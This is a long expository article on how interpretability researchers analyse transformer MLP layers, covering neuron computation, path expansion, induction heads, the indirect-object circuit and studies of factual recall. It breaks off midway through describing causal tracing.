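# Interpreting the MLP Layers of Transformers

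## What does an MLP layer compute, and how does it differ from an attention head?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network built from a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward layer" or FFN), which transforms the information at each place separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these parts compute from a trained model's weights and internal activity. Progress has been slower on MLP layers than on attention heads, though MLP layers hold most of a model's weights.

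### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turns each input token into a vector of 768 numbers, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lays out in a walk-through of the model. This vector, the token's embedding, is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Within a layer the attention heads come first and the MLP second. If $x$ is the stream at one position when the layer begins, then

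$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The order matters, because the MLP gets as input whatever the heads of the same layer have just brought in from other positions.

After the last layer (GPT-2 has 12), the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total to get probabilities for the next token. In a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 would become 88% and 12%. Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024)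 gives this decomposition in full.

Before each set of heads and each MLP, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the stream vector and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, so analysts fold it into the neighbouring weights. The division only rescales the whole vector, and they usually treat the factor as a constant. The equations below omit normalisation.

### The MLP as a sum over neurons

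A standard MLP layer with $n$ hidden units, or neurons, computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i .$$

Each neuron has a vector of input weights $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a vector of output weights $v_i$. The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ measures how far the stream points in the direction $w_i$. The layer adds the bias and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get a single number, the neuron's activation. It then multiplies $v_i$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The original transformer used the ReLU for $\sigma$, $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero, while GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smoother version. In many models, the layer also adds an output bias, a constant vector that doesn't affect the discussion below.

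GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, four times the width of its residual stream. Each neuron's activation depends only on $x$, not on the other neurons in the layer, and the neurons' outputs add up. The layer applies the same weights at every token position, and its output at each position depends only on its input at that position.

Most current models have a gated version instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several of these, and the one now in widest use is SwiGLU:

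$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A gated neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation is $\sigma(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. This changes how we have to describe a neuron, because a gated neuron can add or subtract its output weights depending on the sign of $u_i \cdot x$, while a ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of them.

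The third weight matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. On a text-infilling task, log-perplexity, a measure of error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU on held-out text. He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

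### Where the weights are

For a residual stream of width $d$, the attention heads of one standard layer together have four $d \times d$ matrices (for queries, keys, values and outputs), or $4d^2$ weights. An MLP with $4d$ neurons has an input matrix and an output matrix with $4d^2$ weights each, so it holds $8d^2$ weights, two thirds of the layer's total. For GPT-2, which has 12 layers of width 768, the formula gives $12 \times 12 \times 768^2 = 84{,}934{,}656$ weights outside the embeddings, exactly matching the model configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). About 56.6 million of them are in MLP layers. Gating does not change the ratio if the designers narrow the MLP layer to compensate. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives $8d^2$ weights per MLP layer for both GPT-2 and Llama-2, which uses gating.

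In many newer models, the MLP layers' share of the weights is higher than two thirds, because several attention heads share the same keys and values, which leaves attention with fewer weights. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with 52 layers, a residual stream of width 6,656 and 19,968 gated neurons per layer. Each MLP layer has three 6,656 × 19,968 matrices, so together the MLP layers have about 20.7 billion weights, or 82% of the 25.16 billion in the model's transformer layers.

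Mixture-of-experts models have an even larger share of their parameters in MLPs. They replace each MLP layer with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion parameters under MLPs and less than one billion under attention. Only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer run for each token, but MLPs still account for roughly 70% of the weights that run.

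### What an attention head does instead

An attention head has a much more regular job. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{k}}\right),$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the head (64 in GPT-2). The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern: for each position $i$, a set of weights over position $i$ and all earlier ones that add up to 1. The matrix $W_{QK}$, the product of the query and key weights, determines the pattern, that is, where the head looks. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of the value and output weights, determines what the head copies from the positions it looks at. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and one can study them separately. A head that always looks at the previous token and copies its identity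 has a simple description on both sides.

Suppose one runs the model on a text, saves all the attention patterns, and runs it again with the patterns held at their saved values. Each head is now a linear map. It takes vectors from some positions, multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds them in elsewhere. In a model that has only attention heads, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The saved patterns still need explaining, and they are not linear in the input, but the score behind each of them involves only two stream vectors and one matrix. (Muse Glimmer also has "gated attention", which in its usual form multiplies a head's output by a further factor computed from the stream. There one would have to hold the gates fixed as well.)

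An attention head moves information between positions and is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, whereas an MLP layer is nonlinear and acts on each position separately. Fixing part of the computation helps much less with an MLP. A ReLU layer becomes linear if we record which neurons are on and hold that fixed, but which neurons are on is most of what we wanted to know.

### A neuron that detects two features at once

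The benefit of the nonlinearity is easiest to see in a single neuron. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the stream, and the length of the stream vector along that direction as the feature's strength.

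If two features have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 1) and bias −1 computes their logical AND, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. For this reason, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses this neuron as its basic building block. The table compares it with a gated neuron that has gate weights (1, 0), second input weights (0, 1) and no bias.

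| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | ReLU neuron | Gated neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No fixed linear map can compute this AND, even with a constant added. If $a x_1 + b x_2 + c$ is zero in the first three rows, then $c$, $a$ and $b$ must all be zero, so the fourth row is also zero. The ReLU version computes an AND only while the features stay at 0 or 1. As the last row shows, one feature at triple strength activates it alone. The gated neuron multiplies the two features, so it outputs zero unless both are present.

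Elhage and colleagues describe a small failure of attention-only models that such a neuron could fix. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. At the position of "at", an MLP layer after the head receives two features, "the current token is 'at'" and, from the head, "'keep' came earlier". A neuron that fires only when both are present can raise the logit of "bay" after "keep at" without raising it after "keep in". A model could also use a separate head for each preposition, but in GPT-2 a head has 196,608 weights, while a neuron has 1,537.

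In a real model the two features are directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and $w$ is their sum (if the directions are perpendicular and of unit length). A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, but a GPT-2 layer has only 3,072 neurons, so it can't have a separate neuron for every pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that far fewer neurons suffice if only a few features are present at a time and each neuron helps compute many pairs. This is a case of superposition, in which a model represents more features in a space than the space has dimensions.

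### Why neurons, and not just any directions

Interpretability researchers look at individual neurons because the architecture singles them out. Elhage and colleagues say a vector has a privileged basis when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the vector's coordinates. A purely linear two-matrix network has no privileged basis in its hidden layer, because one could rotate the hidden vector by any amount and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing the network's output. Its individual hidden coordinates would therefore have no special meaning.

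A ReLU in between breaks this. For example, a ReLU maps the hidden vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, the model's choice of coordinates matters, which makes neurons a sensible first guess for the units of an MLP's computation. They may not be the right units, though, and some researchers prefer to train a substitute with its own units, such as a transcoder, a wide network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input.

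The layer's output, by contrast, is a weighted sum of output vectors $v_i$ that point in many different directions, and no later operation acts on its coordinates one by one. The layer adds this sum to the residual stream, and every later component first multiplies the stream by a matrix that could be adjusted to cancel a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. After adjusting the normalisation so that it too was unaffected by rotation, they applied a random rotation to every matrix that connects to the stream, and the model's test loss hardly changed.

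In trained models, however, some stream coordinates behave differently from the rest, although nothing in the architecture requires this. In a 200-million-parameter model, the same team found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 of its 1,280 stream coordinates taking extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In its small models, the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. The effect is not a reason to interpret single coordinates of an MLP's output as meaningful.

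### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a part of the model, with its internal connections, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Rai and colleagues recount that the word first meant a graph whose nodes are features, and that later work widened it to include graphs of components such as heads and MLP layers. The difference matters for MLPs because a circuit with "the MLP of layer 5" as a node shows where a computation happens but doesn't explain it.

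To test whether a component belongs in a circuit, researchers usually ablate it, setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the model does at the task. The average is often safer because some components are never zero in normal use, so zeroing them may make later layers fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. Zero is a normal value for a ReLU neuron that is off on most text. Zeroing a single neuron removes one term from the layer's sum and leaves the other terms unchanged, although every later layer then receives a slightly different residual stream. A small drop in performance is weak evidence that the neuron did nothing, since another component may supply the same information.

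## Why did early circuit analysis concentrate on attention heads?

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues trained one- and two-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, and worked out how these models compute their logits. They left out the MLP layers partly for mathematical convenience and partly because they had "much less success" interpreting them. They called the omission "a major weakness of our work".

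### Path expansion

In a model with no layers, the logits at position $i$ are $W_U W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logits depend only on the current token, so the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which.

Adding one layer of attention heads puts extra terms into the residual stream, and multiplying the stream by $W_U$ gives

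$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

Every term is a path from an input token to the logits. The first path skips the layer, and each of the others goes through one head. With the attention patterns $A^h$ fixed, each path is a product of weight matrices that one can compute without running the model. The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries show how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. For example, one head raises the logit of "nes" after "K" if "Israel" came earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. An eigenvalue test classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as mostly copying, meaning that they raised the logit of whatever token they attended to. Each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the tables are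 not a short description of the model.

With two layers, the same expansion also gives paths through two heads in a row. If each layer has 12 heads, there is 1 path that skips both layers, 24 that use one head and 144 that use two. A two-head path behaves like an extra head, with the attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the matrix $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, ablating all the two-head paths made little difference to the loss, so they could concentrate on the other paths.

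The number of paths grows quickly with depth. An attention-only model of GPT-2's size, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. Even without MLP layers, researchers would have had to rely more on experiments to study deeper models.

### What goes wrong with an MLP layer

Suppose we put an MLP layer after the heads in the one-layer model. The input to a neuron is still a sum over paths, since $w \cdot x$ is linear in the stream:

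$$w \cdot x_i = w^{\top} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, w^{\top} W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The neuron's effect on the logits is also simple. It is the activation times the fixed vector $W_U v$. The nonlinearity in between causes the difficulty, because $\sigma(a+b)$ does not generally equal $\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)$. For example, the neuron from the previous section detects "at" preceded by "keep". The direct path contributes 1 because the current token is "at", a head contributes 1 because "keep" came earlier, and the bias is −1. The activation is 1, but either path alone would give 0, so the output cannot be split into a part due to "at" and a part due to "keep".

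For a ReLU layer one can write the whole computation as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V D(x)\,(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ contains the input weights, $V$ the output weights, and $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Holding $D$ fixed makes the layer linear, as noted earlier, so path expansion works again. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, each with its own linear map. For 3,072 neurons, that is about $6 \times 10^{924}$. Most of these patterns can't occur when the input has only 768 dimensions, but the upper limit is still above $10^{748}$. GPT-2's GELU neurons don't switch cleanly on and off, so for GPT-2 even this description is an approximation.

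Attention patterns also change with the input, so I think freezing them differs only in degree from freezing the MLP's switches. A person can often look at a frozen attention pattern and describe it ("this head attends to the previous token"), but can't do the same with a list of 3,072 unlabelled switches. Attribution graphs, a later method, make the opposite choice and leave the attention patterns unexplained.

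Elhage and colleagues thought the way forward was to work out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it and what later layers do with it, but they had trouble forming hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a comment from February 2023, Chris Olah, one of the team, still described MLP layers as their paper's biggest weakness and said the team had suspected that superposition was the cause.

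### Induction heads

The main discovery in the attention-only models was the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also contains the information that the preceding token was "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head uses this information to attend to "sat" and copies it. A one-layer model can't do this, because the information has to be in place before the induction head can use it. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

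Elhage and colleagues could check this account against the weights of the two-layer model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models, many of them with MLP layers. Analysing the weights was much harder in large models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour instead. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

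"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads account for in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. When a change to the architecture let even one-layer models form induction heads, they showed the jump too.

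"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports direct evidence for small attention-only models, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning. The paper calls the same experiment "only suggestive" for models with MLP layers. In those models, some in-context learning could come from heads and MLP layers working together, and ablating a head also changes the input to later MLP layers. The paper includes no ablations for its full-scale models, and it states that induction heads in models with MLP layers could not yet be reverse engineered.

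### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a complete model, GPT-2 small. In a typical example of the task, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

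They found a circuit of 26 attention heads:

| Role | Heads | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
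| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are gone |

The team traced the circuit backwards from the logits using path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced a single head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three random names. They let this change spread only along chosen paths, freezing the other heads and recomputing the MLP layers. A "direct" path from a head to the logits could therefore pass through several MLP layers, and the team counted those layers' effect as part of the head's effect.

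With every head outside it ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. All twelve MLP layers were still running normally, so this result shows that the 26 heads plus every MLP layer can do most of the task. The circuit was also incomplete as an account of the heads. A search for sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model found cases where their logit differences were then as much as 3.09 apart.

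In an appendix, Wang and colleagues did ablate MLP layers. Removing the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. Removing any other single MLP layer had little effect, but removing all eleven later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later layers may compensate for one another when only one is missing, as attention heads in the same model do. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. But the eleven MLP layers contain 61% of the model's non-embedding weights, so the failure could also be due to general damage. The team left the question to future work. Their circuit remains a standard point of comparison, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task on GPT-2 small partly for that reason.

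### The first MLP layer as part of the embedding

The first MLP layer probably matters so much in GPT-2 small because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The direct path therefore gives token $b$ after token $a$ the logit $e_b \cdot e_a$, the dot product of their embeddings, which is also the logit of $a$ after $b$. Language isn't symmetric in this way ("Obama" often follows "Barack", but the reverse is rare), so the model may use its first MLP layer to turn the raw embedding into something more useful.

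*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested how much the later layers still need the raw embedding by subtracting it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the rest of the model can get the token information it needs from elsewhere in the stream. The paper therefore defines an "effective embedding" that includes the first MLP layer, computed with attention ablated so that it depends only on the token.

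Wang and colleagues had relied on something similar. To check that name movers copy names, they took the residual stream after the first MLP layer, applied a head's output-value matrix and unembedded the result. For name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit therefore does use an MLP layer, though not as one of its nodes. This also helps explain the ablation result, because averaging the first MLP layer's output probably erases much of the information about which name is which. It is less clear how far this applies to models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

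### Does attention only move information?

Only attention can move information between positions, but it also does some processing. A duplicate-token head has to compare two tokens to find a repeat, and a pair of heads in a model with no MLP layers can carry out the whole induction algorithm. The common summary that attention moves information and MLP layers process it is therefore a simplification. Rai and colleagues give a version of this summary in their survey, crediting MLP layers with recalling knowledge, arithmetic and most feature extraction.

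The early results also depend on the choice of tasks. In induction and indirect-object identification, the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to find and copy it. MLP layers matter much more when the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) examined how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3". When decoded into tokens, the model's intermediate state usually gave the last item of the sequence ("3") somewhere in the seventh to ninth MLP layers, and the next item ("4") from the tenth onwards. The first and tenth MLP layers were highly important, though other components probably contribute too.

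Arithmetic is a clearer case. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that GPT-J, a larger model, relies mostly on MLP layers at the last token to compute a sum. Rai and colleagues list circuits for four arithmetic operations in Llama3-8B that include every MLP layer but only 6 to 20 attention heads. Researchers have also looked mainly to MLP layers to explain factual recall, the subject of the next section.

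The division of labour can also change with the architecture. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, writing the ones digit first. For 395 the model must write 2, 0, 4, 0, which means changing the 5 and then carrying twice. They compared a standard MLP layer with a mixture-of-experts layer of about the same total size, which had four experts and used one per token. Both versions reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then set the MLP layer's output to zero and counted how many output digits were still correct:

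| MLP layer | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 11.9% |
| Standard, as narrow as one expert | 23.7% |
| Mixture of experts, learned routing | 44.3% |
| Mixture of experts, random fixed routing | 49.1% |

Attention alone scored close to chance, about 10%, in the standard model, but got almost half the digits right in the mixture-of-experts model. Giving each token a smaller MLP explains roughly 12 points of the difference. Smithline and Mascioli attribute the other 21 to splitting the inputs among different experts. Learning where to send each token doesn't seem to matter, since random routing did at least as well. The experts were also strong enough for the task, since they could learn it perfectly with attention frozen at its random starting values.

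These are averages over five training runs, and the learned-routing figure varied a lot between them (±12.5 points). The effect was also much smaller on other tasks. In addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, accuracy without the MLP layer was 7.5% for the model with experts and 1.3% for the model without them. On a task that involved counting how often each token appears in a sequence, accuracy without the MLP layer was near chance for every architecture. Attention carried more of the count information in the mixture-of-experts version, but it still couldn't produce the answer on its own. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that mixture-of-experts models in general rely less on their MLP layers, and results from one-layer models trained on toy tasks can't establish that.

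## Do MLP layers store facts?

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT-2 continues with "Seattle". That word isn't in the prompt, so the association has to come from the weights, and most researchers have looked for it in the MLP layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple version of the idea. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and the layer's output has a feature for "in San Francisco". A single large weight between the two would then store the fact. Experiments support a weaker claim. MLP layers are responsible for much of the recall of facts, but attention heads seem to store some facts too, and attempts to find a fact in a handful of neurons have not held up well.

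Most of these experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, models from 2018 to 2021 with ungated MLP layers. The numerical results may not carry over to current models.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared the MLP layer with an older design called a neural memory. A neural memory holds pairs of vectors, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For an input $x$ it returns

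$$\text{MN}(x) = \sum_i \text{softmax}_i(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

An MLP layer computes almost the same thing as a key-value memory with softmax weights, with a neuron's input weights $w_i$ as the key, its output weights $v_i$ as the value, and its activation in place of the softmax weight. The activations don't have to add up to 1, so many neurons can contribute strongly at once. Any two-layer network has this form, even an untrained one, so the comparison is interesting only if the keys match recognisable patterns in text and the values raise the probability of suitable continuations.

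To check the keys, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its training set and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern.

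A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word, while from layer 10 up, more of them concerned meaning. Deleting the last token of a neuron's top examples also changed its activation less in the upper layers, which is evidence of the same shift that doesn't rely on human judgement.

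I would be wary of reading too much into the annotation, were it not for this second test.

The training set has over 100 million tokens, so the 25 prefixes are extreme cases. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, which means the average neuron must be active on a large share of all text, most of which nobody looked at. It is also unclear how many patterns the annotators would have found in random directions, because they had none for comparison.

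Geva and colleagues read a value by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, as if that neuron alone determined the prediction, and taking the token with the highest score. They compared this token with the one that came next in the neuron's top training example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rose to as much as 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, since "the" makes up roughly 5% of English text and a set of values that all favoured "the" might match just as often.

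The 100 values with the most concentrated predictions give better evidence. Nearly all of them were in the upper layers, and for 46 of them the favoured token followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 examples. One neuron favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top examples, such as "owing in large". We can't learn much about the lower layers from this test, because projecting output weights onto the vocabulary assumes that a layer writes in the same coordinates that the unembedding reads. If lower layers don't, their values will look meaningless regardless of their function.

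Even where single neurons act like memories, the layer usually doesn't return just one of them. On 4,000 held-out prefixes, Geva and colleagues compared the top token for a layer's whole output with the top token for each of its 4,096 neurons. In every layer, the output's top token matched no neuron's top token for at least 68% of prefixes. The matches were often easy cases, with a common word such as "the" or "of" as the token in 60% of them and a prefix shorter than five tokens in 43%. So a layer's output usually blends hundreds of contributions, which doesn't fit well with the idea of looking up an entry in a table.

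### Output weights that promote groups of words

A follow-up paper stopped looking for single next tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked which groups of tokens a neuron makes more likely. If a neuron has activation $a_i$ and $e_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, then adding the neuron's output to the stream $x$ gives

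$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

If $a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$ is 1, the token becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token that the neuron doesn't affect. The activation is the same for every token, so the ranking of tokens depends only on $v_i$ and one can read it from the weights. (In a gated layer the activation can be negative, which reverses the ranking.)

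Annotators looked for patterns in the 30 top-ranked tokens of each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 small and 160 in the Wikipedia model. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's included "which", "whose" and "whom". This time the annotators also saw random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern. For single neurons and whole layers, it leaves out patterns of stop words or punctuation.

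| Vector | GPT-2 small | Wikipedia model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output weights of one neuron | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vector | 16% | 22.7% |
| Output of a whole layer | 11.8% | 19.7% |

People readily find patterns in lists of words, as the results for random vectors show, but more than twice as many of the real neurons' top tokens fitted a pattern. The low figures for whole layers are consistent with the earlier finding that a layer's output doesn't resemble its parts. In GPT-2, however, almost two thirds of the neurons' top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without context.

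The same paper also has causal evidence. Raising the weight of 10 output vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. The paper also concludes that MLP layers mostly work by promoting tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a layer displaced the leading token, the layer's ten largest contributions still raised that token's score slightly, by 0.1 on average. The token lost its place because other tokens gained more. In the Wikipedia model, the average contributions were close to zero either way, so the evidence there is weaker.

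These papers assume that neurons are the right units to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this assumption. It reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common learned alternative.

### Knowledge neurons

Favouring words for drinks is some way from knowing that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons responsible for particular facts in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a text. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they gave each neuron the score

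$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when one sets the activation to $a$. As written, the integral comes out as $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, which is the probability lost by zeroing that neuron.

A high score on one prompt could reflect the wording, so they repeated this with several phrasings of each fact. They kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum for most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between 2 and 5, so the number isn't a discovery about BERT.

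Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation (such as the capitals of two countries) shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The zeroing result partly follows from the method, which selects the neurons whose removal most lowers the right answer's probability. Zeroing them also leaves most of that probability in place, so the fact can't depend on these few neurons alone.

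Dai and colleagues also collected sentences from the web and blanked out a word in each. A fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the blank hid the fact's answer, compared with 0.019 in sentences that mentioned only the subject. But the blank in the second group hid a random word, so a neuron that merely helps to predict "Dublin" near "Ireland" and "capital" would also pass this test.

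The main worry about this approach is that the neurons may capture associations between words rather than facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) separates the finding that MLP layers capture simple patterns from the claim that they store knowledge, which it calls ambitious. One way to test that claim is to check what else changes when the model's answer changes. If the model stored a fact in the ordinary sense, we would expect the new answer to hold when the question is rephrased or reversed, and to affect related answers.

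Researchers still use knowledge neurons, which can help track or influence a model's answers even if the answers aren't stored in them. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, used them to track factual recall during reasoning. They found that models sometimes took shortcuts instead of recalling the facts they needed, and that strengthening recall improved the reasoning.

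### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked with whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as the one about the Space Needle:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually fails to produce "Seattle".
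3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

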